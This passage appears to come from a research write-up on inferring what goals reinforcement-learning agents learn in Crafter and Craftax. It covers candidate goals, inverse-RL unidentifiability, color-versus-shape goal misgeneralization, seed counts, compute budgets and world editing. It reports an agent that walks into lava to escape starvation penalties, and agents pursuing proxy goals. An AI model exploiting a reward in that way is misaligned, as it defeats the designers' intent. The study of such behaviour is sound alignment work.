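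Staying alive adds to the overlap. A diamond-seeker that lives long enough will drink, eat a cow and wake up after sleep, which brings its total to 13 achievements. It may well also defeat a zombie and a skeleton and place a stone in self-defense. That leaves six achievements it has little reason to unlock: making the three swords, collecting a sapling, planting it and eating the ripe plant. An agent that regularly unlocks these six probably wants more than the diamond, although swords help in fights and plants provide food.

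Skilled players differ on these optional achievements. Hafner recorded 100 games by five human experts. They made a wood pickaxe in every game, but they made a wood sword in only 45% of games and planted a sapling in 24%.

An achievement is also weak evidence of a goal if an agent with no goal unlocks it just as often. For comparison, Hafner's baseline results, which cover one million steps of training, include an agent that acted at random and two that trained without any reward from the game. RND looked for unfamiliar images, and Plan2Explore looked for situations from which it expected to learn the most. DreamerV2, which learns a model of the game and practices inside it, trained on the normal reward. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each agent unlocked a given achievement.

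| Achievement | Random | RND | Plan2Explore | DreamerV2 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wake up | 93.6 | 7.8 | 47.8 | 92.8 | 73.0 |
| Collect sapling | 50.2 | 34.1 | 25.5 | 86.6 | 67.0 |
| Collect drink | 9.3 | 52.1 | 48.7 | 80.0 | 92.0 |
| Collect wood | 24.4 | 49.6 | 46.8 | 92.7 | 100.0 |
| Place table | 4.4 | 16.7 | 16.3 | 85.7 | 100.0 |
| Eat cow | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 17.1 | 89.0 |

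A 93% success rate for waking up is not evidence of a goal, since agents acting at random do as well. Nor are drinking and collecting wood clear evidence, because agents that only look for novelty do both in about half of their episodes. Exploration should therefore be on the list of candidate goals. Neither random agents nor novelty-seeking agents ate cows in even 1% of episodes, so an agent that often eats them has learned to.

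Full Craftax has more such overlaps. According to Zabounidis and colleagues, a ladder leading down stays blocked until the player has killed eight monsters on that floor. An agent that fights everything in the dungeon could want the rewards for defeating monsters or access to the next floor.

### An agent that hunts cows

Suppose that an agent trained in Craftax-Classic often walks up to cows and kills them. Three candidate goals would explain this:

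- **A:** unlock the Eat Cow achievement once.
- **B:** keep the food level up.
- **C:** attack any cow in view.

Goal A comes straight from the reward. Goal B is a means to survival, and goal C is a simple proxy, since a cow is always in front of the player when the achievement unlocks. The candidates' predictions depend on whether food is low or full and whether the player has already eaten a cow in this episode.

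| Food | Cow already eaten in this episode? | A: unlock Eat Cow once | B: keep food up | C: attack any cow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No | Hunts | Hunts | Attacks |
| Low | Yes | Ignores the cow | Hunts | Attacks |
| Full | No | Hunts | Ignores the cow | Attacks |
| Full | Yes | Ignores the cow | Ignores the cow | Attacks |

An agent with any of the three candidate goals should hunt when its food is low and it has not eaten a cow. This case therefore can't distinguish the goals, but it does test whether the agent can catch a cow. If the agent fails here, it may lack that skill, and its behavior in the other three cases would then be weak evidence of its goal.

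Separating the three candidates takes two cases, because in each case the agent can only hunt the cow or not. In the first case, the agent is full and has not yet had a meal. In the second, it is hungry and has eaten before. An agent that hunts only in the first case fits A, one that hunts only in the second fits B, and one that hunts in both fits C.

The experimenter should also expect results that fit none of A, B and C. Hunting or not hunting in four cases gives 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns, and A, B and C account for only three. For example, an agent that hunts only when it is hungry and has not yet eaten a cow matches no column of the table.

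One of the remaining 13 patterns is especially likely. In the table, each agent has only one goal, but the training reward covers 22 achievements. An agent that wants all of them will hunt its first cow for the achievement and later cows when it is hungry, because starving would prevent it from unlocking the remaining achievements. It ignores a cow only when it is full and has already eaten one. This agent differs from B only in the third row and from C only in the fourth. In practice, the second row therefore separates A from B only if the agent has no other reason to stay alive.

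Training episodes already contain some of this evidence, because each one starts with full food and no cow eaten, the case in the third row. An agent that wants only to keep its food up would leave the first cows alone and collect the reward later, once it was hungry. If recordings from training show the agent killing cows within its first few steps, they are evidence against B in its pure form.

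The usual statistics are too coarse to show any of this. The analysis scripts in Hafner's code repository read how many times the agent unlocked each achievement in an episode, but keep only whether it did so at least once. An agent that eats one cow in each episode therefore gets the same success rate as one that eats twenty. According to its documentation, EnvPool's version of Craftax has a similar limit, because it reports an earned achievement only at the end of the episode. To compare the candidate goals, the experimenter has to log the food level, the cows in view and every attack at each step.

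### The missing list of achievements

Goal A has a further problem. An agent that wants to eat one cow per episode has to know whether it has already done so. Crafter's image does not show this, and neither does Craftax-Classic's numerical observation. Zabounidis and colleagues break down its 1,345 inputs as follows:

| Part of the observation | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Map: 7 × 9 cells, each with 17 values for the type of terrain and 4 for creatures | 1,323 |
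| Inventory: six materials and six tools | 12 |
| Levels of health, food, water and rest | 4 |
| Direction the player faces | 4 |
| Light level, and whether the player is asleep | 2 |
| Total | 1,345 |

The parts add up to exactly the size of the observation, so it does not include a list of the 22 achievements. The food level rises when the player eats a cow but then falls again, and nothing else in the observation records the meal.

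The observation in full Craftax also lacks a record of achievements. The map takes up 9 × 11 × 83 = 8,217 of its 8,268 numbers. The other 51 describe the inventory, potions, levels and attributes, direction, armor and a few special conditions, and are too few to include a yes-or-no entry for each of the 67 achievements. The itemized list by Matthews and colleagues contains no such record either. EnvPool's developers test their version against the official code and report that the numerical observations match exactly. They describe these observations as the local map, entities, inventory and player status, and their program outputs achievements separately.

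An experimenter can confirm that the observation doesn't show whether the player has eaten a cow in the release they are using. They copy a game state, change only the entry that records whether the player has eaten a cow, and compare the two observations, which should be identical. Unlike eating a cow, some other achievements leave permanent traces in the observations of full Craftax. For example, one input shows whether the player has learned the fireball spell, and another gives the current floor.

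An agent without memory therefore cannot pursue goal A as stated. It chooses its action from the current observation alone, so it cannot distinguish two situations that differ only in whether it has eaten a cow. It has to behave the same way in the first and second rows of the table, and the same way in the third and fourth, but goal A requires different behavior within each pair.

Such an agent may end up looking like C instead. Suppose that in situations that look a certain way, the player has not yet eaten a cow 20% of the time. Killing the cow then earns an average achievement reward of:

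0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2

If chasing a cow means giving up less than 0.2 in reward from other activities, the agent does best to attack every time. An observer would see it attack any cow in view, although attacking is just the best available way to collect a reward that the game gives once.

The agent could also learn to rely on clues such as an empty inventory, which usually means that the episode has just begun and a cow is more likely to be worth 1. It might therefore hunt when it carries nothing and stop once it has a stone pickaxe. In normal play this looks a lot like A, but the agent would hunt again in a test where the player has eaten a cow and carries nothing. "Hunt when the inventory is empty" should be listed as a separate candidate, and the experimenter should keep the inventory the same when comparing the rows of the table.

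A is possible only if the agent has memory. Matthews and colleagues trained one network that takes only the current observation and another that includes a gated recurrent unit, which carries information from one step to the next. The recurrent network can in principle remember a meal for the rest of the episode, but it may not learn to. For the "already eaten" rows, this agent has to eat a cow itself before the test, because changing the game's record wouldn't give it a memory of a meal.

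A high score does not show that an agent keeps track of its achievements, because an agent can evidently earn most of the rewards without knowing which ones it already has. In Craftax-Classic, Zabounidis and colleagues' standard agents reached an average return of 19.2 out of a possible 22 without memory and 19.8 with it. Memory made a larger difference in full Craftax, where the figures were 26.9 and 36.7, but they don't show what the agents used their memory for.

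### Shelters, tunnels and plantations

Eating a cow is a simple case because the game rewards it directly. The behaviors Hafner saw after training DreamerV2 for 50 million steps are harder to interpret. Besides the shelters, the agent built tunnel systems and bridges across lakes. It dodged arrows, blocked them with stones, and dug through walls to attack skeletons from the side. It sometimes planted many saplings, defended them against monsters, and ate the fruit.

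Hafner writes that the agent keeps a plantation to ensure a steady supply of food, a version of goal B. But eating a ripe plant is also one of the hardest achievements, which the human experts managed in 8% of their games. Monsters can destroy a sapling before it ripens, so an agent that wanted the achievement just once would also benefit from planting many saplings and guarding them. After eating its first ripe plant, an agent that wants the achievement can abandon the plantation, while an agent that wants the food keeps tending it.

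A shelter has even more possible explanations. It keeps the agent alive and prevents the small penalties for lost health. It also makes it easier to sleep through the night and unlock the Wake Up achievement. The stone that closes the entrance may unlock Place Stone. Or the agent might have learned only to put stones between itself and any zombie in view, which produces something like a shelter when several approach. Tunnels might be a way to reach ore or avoid monsters, or a by-product of mining stone for its own sake.

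These observations suggest candidate goals but are weak evidence for any of them. Hafner examined the behaviors qualitatively and published a video, but did not measure how often or in what circumstances each one occurred. The reward produced these behaviors, but the observations don't show which part of it was responsible.

Other agents trained on similar rewards behave differently. In the full Craftax experiments by Matthews and colleagues, the strongest agent ignored the Eat Plant achievement. The agent that achieved it most often had an added reward for reaching situations unlike those earlier in the same episode. A plantation can therefore also be a side effect of seeking novelty.

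### Many rewards explain the same behavior

The general problem has a name, inverse reinforcement learning: working out from an agent's behavior what reward it is maximizing. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the answer is hardly ever unique. They considered a world with a finite number of states and an observer who knows what the agent does in every one of them. Call the agent's chosen action in each state a₁. For any action a, the matrix Pₐ contains the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state. The vector R lists the reward in each state, and the discount factor γ, which is less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent's behavior is optimal for R exactly when, for every alternative action a:

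(P_a₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

The product (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R gives the value of each state, meaning the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there if it keeps behaving as it does. The inequality requires that no alternative action leads, on average, to states with a higher value. Many vectors R satisfy it, including the one that is zero everywhere, since an agent that gets nothing whatever it does can't do better by changing. To select a single answer, Ng and Russell added preferences of their own that the behavior does not support, such as for rewards under which the agent's choices beat the alternatives by a wide margin.

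Crafter's health reward of 0.1 per point provides an example. Let hₜ be the agent's health at step t. Leaving aside the time limit, its total discounted health reward is:

Σ γᵗ × 0.1 × (hₜ₊₁ − hₜ) = −0.1 × h₀ + 0.1 × (1 − γ) × Σ γᵗhₜ₊₁

The first term on the right depends only on starting health, which the agent cannot influence. With γ = 0.99, the value Matthews and colleagues used, the second term is what the agent would get from a reward of 0.001 per step for each point of health it has. A reward for changes in health and a small, steady reward for being healthy therefore rank all possible behaviors in the same order. An agent could be maximizing either, and editing the world would not show which. Ng, Harada and Russell proved the general rule in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). If Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state, adding γΦ(next state) − Φ(current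 state) to the reward never changes which behavior is best, whatever the rules of the world.

Other ambiguities disappear when the observer watches the agent in more environments. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Amin and Singh let the observer choose these environments. If the observer can keep the same states and actions but set any rules for how actions change the state, a small number of well-chosen environments narrows down the reward as far as possible, to rewards that differ only by a positive scaling factor or an added constant. An observer who must choose from a fixed set of environments can do well by picking the most informative one each time, but several different rewards may still fit the agent's behavior in all of them.

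Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reached a similar conclusion for agents that choose somewhat at random but favor better actions. Many rewards fit such an agent's behavior in a single environment. Observing the agent in two environments with sufficiently different rules can determine the reward up to a constant.

These results support using several test worlds, but they don't carry over fully to Crafter. Most edits in Crafter move a cow or change the food level, which changes the agent's state but not the rules, whereas Amin and Singh change the rules themselves. Crafter edits are still useful because they show what the agent does in states that training rarely or never reached. But they can't identify a single reward on their own, because many rewards still fit even when the observer knows what the agent does in every state, as in Ng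 and Russell.

The experimenter could also change the rules, for example so that cows no longer restore food. In the theory, the agent then behaves optimally under the new rules, but a frozen Crafter agent does not, because its weights still reflect the old ones. If it keeps attacking cows when hungry, it may be seeking the food it used to get, or it may attack whenever the food number is low. An agent without memory cannot learn that cows no longer restore food, so both descriptions predict the same behavior in every world.

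Trained agents also make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an observer who sees only behavior cannot separate what an agent wants from how badly it plans, even by preferring simpler explanations. A starving agent that ignores a cow might not care about food, or it might want food and not recognize the cow as a source of it. To choose between these explanations, the experimenter needs to assume something about the agent's skill. Evidence for that assumption has to come from the agent's training and from tests in which every candidate goal calls for the same action.

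## Training enough agents, and making them competent enough

To study which goal a certain kind of training tends to produce, the experimenter needs to train many agents, each with its own seed. The agents also have to play well enough to reach the candidate goals. Training more agents and training each one for longer both take computing time, so a fixed amount of it allows either many short runs or a few long ones.

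### One hundred agents trained the same way

Besides the CoinRun experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then tested them in mazes that contained a red line and a yellow gem. The agents generally went to the gem, as if they had learned to seek the color rather than the shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) repeated the experiment with more than 1,000 agents and over 10 million test episodes.

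They made this feasible by simplifying the game. They used only 5 by 5 mazes without dead ends, which cut a training run from about 40 GPU-hours to 40 GPU-minutes. They also redrew the objects in pure colors, because shrinking the image for the agent had made the line invisible about half the time, but the gem only about a fifth of the time.

In their first experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents with identical settings but different training seeds, and tested each one in the same 1,000 new mazes. They measured skill by the number of steps an agent took to reach either object, which averaged 4 for a trained agent and 96 for a random one. They measured preference by how often the agent reached one object before the other. An agent heading for one object sometimes walks over the other by accident. This happened about 20% of the time in a test where the second object was invisible,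 so they treat reaching an object first in 80% of mazes as a full preference for it.

Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line. Several had no preference but navigated just as well. When the experimenters replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem. If they had trained only one agent, they could have concluded from the green-line test either that agents learn shape or that they learn color, depending on the training seed.

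The explanation has more to do with color than shape. A computer image has red, green and blue channels, and yellow is red and green together, so an agent can find a yellow line using the red channel, the green channel or both. In the test, an agent that relies on the green channel sees the green line, while one that relies on the red channel sees only the gem. Training favors neither channel, so which one an agent relies on is arbitrary.

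Ramanauskas and Şimşek checked this with 100 new agents trained on plain black backgrounds. The agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green line. Their choices partly predicted whether they preferred the yellow gem to the red line (R² = 0.56). One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape.

They then trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three color channels, and tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects. Some behaviors occurred in only one agent. For example, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.

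The training seed in these experiments determined both the network's initial weights and the training mazes, so the results do not show which was responsible. In Crafter, an experimenter can investigate this by fixing the initial world seed and changing only the weight seed.

The mix-up between color channels could happen in Crafter too, since its agents take images as input. It is less likely with the numerical observations in Craftax-Classic, where each type of terrain has its own input. Other arbitrary choices remain, such as whether an agent tracks its progress by its pickaxe or its stock of stone.

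### How many training seeds are enough

Suppose that a share p of training runs produces agents with a certain goal. The probability that at least one of n agents has it is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An experimenter who trains 10 agents has a 65% chance of seeing a goal that arises in one run in 10, and a 2% chance of seeing one that arises in one run in 500. To have a 95% chance of seeing the rarer goal, the experimenter would need to train about 1,500 agents.

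The same formula limits what the experimenter can conclude when all the agents agree. If 10 out of 10 agents pursue the diamond, up to 26% of training runs could still produce agents that pursue something else, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 100 out of 100, the limit falls to 3%. Testing each of the 10 agents in another thousand worlds would show more clearly what those agents do, but the 26% would stay the same. The margin of error on any claim about a kind of training therefore depends mainly on the number of agents.

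Ten training seeds per condition are therefore enough to show what usually happens, but far too few to rule out exceptions. Hafner used ten, as did Matthews and colleagues in their main experiments.

### What a training run costs

Matthews and colleagues timed six environments on one machine with a single RTX 4090 graphics card. For each environment, they doubled the number of copies running in parallel until the machine ran out of memory, and reported the best speed. The speeds include learning time, except for MineRL. Procgen is the collection of games that includes CoinRun.

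| Environment | Steps per second | Copies in parallel | Time for 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craftax-Classic | 405,618 | 4,096 | 41 minutes |
| Craftax | 266,961 | 4,096 | 62 minutes |
| Procgen | 7,638 | 1,024 | 36 hours |
| NetHack | 5,628 | 64 | 49 hours |
| Crafter | 1,580 | 1,024 | 7.3 days |
| MineRL (random actions) | 133 | 8 | 87 days |

Most of the difference in speed between Crafter and the two Craftax games comes from running the game and the learning algorithm together on the graphics card. The type of observation also matters, because Crafter provides only images, while the Craftax timings used numerical observations, which Matthews and colleagues say run about ten times faster.

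A third factor is how Craftax starts new episodes. JAX cannot perform a calculation for some parallel copies and skip it for others. The standard approach is therefore to generate a new world for every copy at every step, in case the player has just died. Each world in full Craftax has nine floors, and because episodes usually last hundreds of steps, the program throws away more than 99% of the worlds it generates.

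Matthews and colleagues instead use "optimistic resets". At each step, the program generates one new world for every 16 copies and gives these worlds to the copies whose episodes have just ended. With 1,024 copies, it generates 64 worlds. If an episode lasts 200 steps on average, about five copies need a new world at each step, and the probability that more than 64 need one is below 1 in 10 billion. This roughly doubles the speed of Craftax.

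The calculation assumes that episodes end at different times. If an experimenter started all the copies together and stopped every episode after 200 steps, up to 1,024 copies would need a new world at the same moment and would have to share 64. The agents would then see far fewer different worlds than there were episodes.

These speeds make it possible to work out a budget. A study with 8 training conditions, 10 training seeds for each and 1 billion steps per run needs 80 billion steps:

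- Craftax: 80 billion ÷ 266,961 ≈ 300,000 seconds, or about 83 GPU-hours
- Craftax-Classic: 80 billion ÷ 405,618 ≈ 197,000 seconds, or about 55 GPU-hours
- Crafter: 80 billion ÷ 1,580 ≈ 50.6 million seconds, or about 586 days on one machine

One machine could train 1,000 agents, the same number as in the color and shape experiments, in Craftax-Classic in about a month.

The real cost will be higher. These are best-case speeds, and Matthews and colleagues needed 51 minutes, not 41, for a full run in Craftax-Classic. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning*, measured only about 13,500 steps per second for PPO in Craftax-Classic on the same model of graphics card, a thirtieth of the best-case figure. The budget also leaves out:

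- Tuning. Trying 20 settings of the learning algorithm in Craftax, with one run each, adds about 21 hours.
- Larger networks. Networks with memory take longer to train, and some candidate goals require memory.
- Image observations. If they slow training tenfold, the 83 hours become about 35 days.
- Testing the trained agents in edited worlds.

The original Crafter is fast enough only for short training runs. Hafner's standard training of 1 million steps takes about 11 minutes at the measured speed, so 80 runs fit into 14 hours. But agents trained this briefly play badly.

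### How well agents play Craftax-Classic

After 1 million steps in Crafter, Hafner's DreamerV2 agent was still far behind the human experts at achievements such as eating a cow. The experts' average reward was 14.3 out of 22, and their summary score was 50.5%. The formula for the score, where sᵢ is the success rate for achievement i in percent, is:

score = exp((1/22) × Σ ln(1 + sᵢ)) − 1

An agent that always unlocks 20 achievements and never the other two gets a score of 65.4%, although it earns about 91% of the maximum reward. The score and the reward can therefore rank players differently, as the results for Craftax-Classic show:

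| Player | Average reward or return | Score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, 5 million steps (Qi and colleagues) | 11.9 | 24.8% |
| PPO with language-model guidance, 5 million steps (Qi and colleagues) | 13.0 | 33.8% |
| Human experts (Hafner, in Crafter) | 14.3 | 50.5% |
| PPO with language-model guidance, 10 million steps (Qi and colleagues) | 14.9 | 43.9% |
| PPO with memory (Zabounidis and colleagues) | 19.8 | – |
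| The same, with information about valid actions (Zabounidis and colleagues) | 20.5 | – |

After 10 million steps, the guided agent earned slightly more reward than the human experts, but its score was lower because the experts were better at the rare achievements. To study an agent's goals, the experimenter needs the success rate for each achievement on the list, not just the reward and the score.

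The last two rows show why. According to Zabounidis and colleagues, as the score rises from 19.8 to 20.5, the share of episodes in which the agent collects a diamond rises from about 20% to about 60%.

Matthews and colleagues consider Craftax-Classic nearly solved. Their agents with memory reliably unlocked 20 of the 22 achievements after 1 billion steps. These agents collected diamonds somewhat reliably but very rarely ate a ripe plant.

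Much longer training doesn't completely fix this. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) trained an agent without memory for 100 billion steps in Craftax-Classic. At their main checkpoint, after 10 billion steps, it collected a diamond in 35% of 10,000 test episodes. Diamonds and ripe plants were still its two weak points at the end of training. They trained one agent this way, so another training seed might have given a noticeably different figure.

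### An agent that walks into lava

A low success rate doesn't always mean that an agent lacks skill. In 69% of the test episodes, the agent that Naderi and colleagues trained died by walking into lava. They argue that it did so because of the reward. In their setup, lava ended the episode without any penalty, while starving cost the agent 0.1 for every health point it lost. For an agent with full health, no prospect of further achievements and no food, the two options compare as follows:

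- Starving: −0.9 in total
- Walking into lava: 0

Just before entering the lava, the agent had full health in 57% of cases. In 99% of cases, its food, water or energy was at 2 or below out of 9. This fits the explanation, but is strong evidence only if such shortages are much less common at other times. The agent may instead have been careless in caves, where lava lies near the ores. Lava deaths were more common in episodes with a diamond (78%) than in those without (64%), which fits both explanations.

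When Naderi and colleagues added a penalty of −2 for dying, the agent stopped walking into lava, and it collected diamonds and ate plants significantly more often. The agent could evidently learn to play better than its original success rates indicated. The result does not show whether it had walked into lava deliberately, because a penalty also teaches an agent that does so by accident to avoid it.

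Version 1.6.0 of Craftax corrected a fault of this kind. Dying in lava now reduces a healthy agent's reward by 0.9 immediately. Starving reduces it by the same amount, but later, so the penalty is discounted more and lava is no longer the better choice. Experimenters should therefore use a corrected version and record how each episode ends. Otherwise, they could mistake an agent that cuts its episodes short for one that doesn't care about diamonds.

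### Records in full Craftax

Agents are much further from the maximum in full Craftax. In Matthews and colleagues' 2024 experiments, agents quickly learned most of the Basic achievements, and memory helped with some of the Intermediate ones. None of the three methods that reward agents for exploring improved the results. Extending training from 1 billion to 10 billion steps hardly helped either.

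Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Craftax*, wrote in November 2025 that the best agent averaged 18% of the maximum reward, or about 41 points out of 226. Zabounidis and colleagues have since reported somewhat higher returns with a network that combines two kinds of memory:

| Agent in full Craftax | Average return | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without memory | 26.9 | 11.9% |
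| PPO with a recurrent network | 36.7 | 16.2% |
| PPO with the combined network | 43.9 | 19.4% |
| The same, choosing only among valid actions | 45.6 | 20.2% |
| The same, also trained to predict which actions are valid | 48.8 | 21.6% |

In the last two rows, the program identifies which actions can have an effect at each step and blocks the others. An agent trained this way can become completely dependent on this help. When the experimenters removed it, the agents that had not learned to predict valid actions fell to a return of −0.9, the return for dying without any achievements. The agent in the last row used its own predictions and got a return of 43.2.

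A study that uses such agents has to give them the same help in its edited worlds. If an edit disables that help by mistake, the agent will appear to have lost its skills, and researchers will learn nothing about its goal from the result.

### Goals that agents can't reach

The experimenter cannot test a goal that depends on an achievement agents rarely reach. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) reports success rates in full Craftax for agents that receive a goal as part of their input. After 1 billion steps, averaged over five training seeds, the agents always succeeded when asked to collect one piece of wood, and 90% of the time when asked for nine. They succeeded 1% of the time when asked for one sapphire, and practically never when asked for two. In ordinary worlds, an agent that wants one sapphire would look the same as an agent that wants five, because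 both would nearly always end up with none.

Rare achievements also provide little data. Suppose an agent eats a ripe plant in 1% of episodes, and the experimenter wants to know whether it abandons its plants afterwards. Ten thousand episodes would give only 100 cases, and these would come from unusual worlds, such as those where few monsters came near the plants.

The experimenter could instead start the player next to a ripe plant. This provides as many cases as needed, but it cannot make up for the missing training. At a success rate of 1%, the plant contributed an average of only 0.01 to the reward per episode, so training could do little to shape how the agent acts around ripe plants. If the agent walks past one, it may not want the plant, or it may never have learned what the plant is.

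One way to find out which goals agents can learn is to train a known-goal agent for each one. If this agent fails too, the training method is probably too weak for that goal, although a reward that comes only at the end of a long chain of steps is also harder to learn from. The experimenter should then mark the goal as untestable, before looking at any results. In Craftax-Classic, current agents are good enough to test goals involving anything up to iron tools. The better agents can also be used to test goals involving diamonds, but mostly not ripe plants. In full Craftax, agents still can't reach most of the deeper floors.

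### Stronger agents may learn different goals

An experimenter can make agents more competent by changing how they train, but this may also change which goal they learn. For example, the penalty for dying helps agents reach the diamond, but it also gives them an incentive to stay alive. If an agent avoids danger in a test, its caution may come from the penalty rather than from the achievement reward that the study is about.

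Extra guidance can have a larger effect. Qi and colleagues used a language model to write a program that takes the game state and outputs goals with priorities, which the agent receives as input. The language model also selects the actions that suit each goal. The program gradually blocks the other actions until about 40% of the way through training, then gradually allows them again, with no blocking in the last fifth. Agents trained this way began collecting diamonds after about 3.7 million steps, while agents trained with ordinary PPO had collected none after 5 million.

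*CODE-SHARP* (Bornemann, Amadori and Cully, 2026) trains agents without the game's own reward. A language model reads the game's source code and writes small programs, each of which defines a skill, its requirements and a reward for completing it. If the chosen skill is making a stone pickaxe and the player has no stone, the program switches to mining stone. If the player has no wood pickaxe either, it switches to making one. At every step, the agent receives only the name of the skill to carry out now. After 100 million steps in Craftax-Classic, these agents could make iron tools and mine diamonds, which agents trained with two earlier methods for inventing goals could not.

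Such an agent can collect diamonds without having the diamond as its goal, because the program keeps track of the long-term plan and the network only has to carry out the next step. This makes the agent a poor subject for studying what the achievement reward teaches. It could still serve as a skilled player for checking whether an edited world is playable.

A sensible compromise is to treat each change as a separate training condition. Of the eight conditions in the budget above, one could use the ordinary reward and another could add a penalty for dying, with ten agents in each. If both groups behave the same way in the tests, the penalty probably didn't affect the goal. If they behave differently, the experimenter learns something about how the reward shapes the goal.

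### Language models as players

A language model can also play the game without being trained on it. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) tested several models in full Craftax. Each turn, the model receives a map made of text symbols, with a legend, and replies with one action. In the more elaborate of two setups, it also keeps notes on its plans and on landmarks, and receives written guidance for the floor it is on.

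With this setup and maximum reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 15.8% of the maximum reward over five episodes, slightly less than the recurrent PPO agent above. The stronger GPT-6 Astra reached 51.4%, or about 116 points, in a single episode. This is more than twice the best average for trained agents, although one episode is too few to show the model's typical score.

These players differ from trained Craftax agents in ways that matter for inferring goals. They start with general knowledge, which may well include Minecraft and perhaps Crafter itself, and they receive instructions in the prompt. The game's reward never changes their weights, so they cannot have learned a goal from it. An experimenter can still change the prompt to test whether a model follows the goal in it.

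The results also depend strongly on how the program presents the game. With the same setup and a high level of reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol earned 11.4% of the maximum reward with the symbol map, 3.7% with images and 0.3% with Craftax's own text description. If a model ignores a diamond, the experimenter has to check that the model can tell where the diamond is before inferring anything about its goals.

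More episodes with GPT-5.6 Sol would show how that model behaves in more worlds, but nobody outside OpenAI can retrain it with ten different seeds. Small open models are more practical to retrain. Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained 25 copies of Qwen3.5-4B, each on a different short game, and performance improved in all six groups of games. If an experimenter trained such a model on the achievement reward, any goal it showed could come from the reward, the prompt or its earlier training on text. To find out which, the experimenter would have to vary the prompt and the reward separately, with several training seeds for each combination.

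## Editing worlds so that candidate goals predict different behavior

Once the agents are competent, the experimenter needs worlds in which the candidate goals lead to different behavior. The least invasive option is to select such worlds from those the game already generates. The experimenter can go further by changing the starting state, moving tiles, changing how objects look or rewriting the rules. Larger edits can separate more goals, but they are also more likely to make the agent's skills fail, and that failure can look like the pursuit of an unexpected goal.

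### Choosing among ordinary worlds

Crafter generates each world from a seed, and a program can read the whole map before the agent takes a step. An experimenter can therefore generate thousands of worlds and keep only those with a certain layout. To separate an iron goal from a diamond goal, for example, they could keep worlds where the nearest iron and the nearest diamond lie in opposite directions from the start. If 1% of worlds qualify, finding 200 test worlds requires about 20,000 candidates. The search takes little compute because no agent has to play the rejected worlds. The selected worlds should also resemble the agent's training worlds, because they come from the same generator.

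The search can find only layouts that the generator produces. No seed starts the player hungry, just as no CoinRun training level had the coin on the left. This limit matters less for an agent that trained in only one world. *World Model Agents with Change-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2025) describes agents that train in a single fixed Crafter world before facing random ones. Such an agent could have learned to walk to a particular spot on the map, and almost any new seed would separate that goal from finding diamonds.

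Selecting worlds for one feature can change others. Matthews and colleagues found that training methods that store worlds with high estimated regret generally stored ones with resources closer to the player's starting point, although the methods did not select for distance. Similarly, worlds selected for distant iron might have smaller mountains or more water. The experimenter should compare the selected worlds with ordinary ones on such features before testing any agent.

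Fixing the list of seeds in advance also helps, because every agent then faces the same worlds. *Automated Skill Discovery for Language Agents through Exploration and Iterative Feedback* (2025) does this for Crafter, with seeds 42 to 51 for single skills and 42 to 61 for whole episodes. But ten worlds is a small sample. The paper counts a skill as learned if the agent succeeds in at least half of ten trials, and an agent with a true success rate of 30% would pass about 15% of the time.

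### Changing the starting state

Craftax holds the whole game state in one object, so an experimenter can copy the state, change it and let the agent play on from there. For example, they can lower the food level, add a pickaxe, move the player or turn day into night.

Such edits easily produce combinations that the agent never saw in training. A player with an iron pickaxe has usually built a table and a furnace, dug into a mountain and gathered some stone. If the edit adds only the pickaxe, the agent sees a late-game tool in a landscape that still looks like the start of the game. A safer method is to record ordinary episodes, copy a state from one of them and change a single number.

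Inventory edits need particular care because agents seem to use the inventory to track their progress. In *Learning to Generalize with Object-centric Agents in the Open World Survival Game* (2022), Stanić, Tang and colleagues found that after 20 million steps, one of their agents without memory had unlocked 21 of Crafter's 22 achievements at least occasionally. They suspected that it read its progress off the inventory display, so they trained other agents with the display hidden. The score of a simple PPO agent fell from 10.3% to 6.9%, while that of a version with memory fell less, from 10.4% to 7.7%.

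If an experimenter gives the agent a stone pickaxe to test whether it wants iron, the agent may act as if it had reached a later stage of the game. For example, it might stop collecting wood even though it still needs some. The experimenter can check for this by giving the agent the same pickaxe in a world with no iron in view.

An edit may also be invisible to the agent. The numerical observation in full Craftax blanks out any cell with a light level below 0.05, and several of the lower floors are dark until the player places torches. A diamond added to a dark cell would be in the game state but missing from the agent's observation. Printing the observation before and after each edit shows whether the change is visible to the agent.

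### Moving and swapping tiles

Matthews and colleagues tried three ways of editing the surface map in full Craftax as part of ACCEL, the regret-based method that edits its stored worlds.

| Edit | What it changes | Changes per edit |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Adds a random number to each of the angles from which Perlin noise shapes the terrain | 100 |
| Swap | Exchanges two different tiles, at least one of them within the central 16 by 16 cells | 10 |
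| Restricted swap | Exchanges only tiles that plausibly replace each other, such as stone and ore or grass and trees | 200 |

Agents behaved differently in the stored worlds produced by swapping than in normal ones. With unrestricted swaps, they collected diamonds in over 30% of episodes, up from 7%. With restricted swaps, they reached the second underground floor in 1% of episodes, compared with almost never in normal worlds. Returns were also significantly higher in the stored worlds under both methods.

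These differences do not show what swapping does by itself, because ACCEL had selected the worlds for high estimated regret and the agents had trained in them. To isolate the effect of swapping, an experimenter would make random swaps, keep every resulting world, and test a frozen agent that had never trained on swapped worlds.

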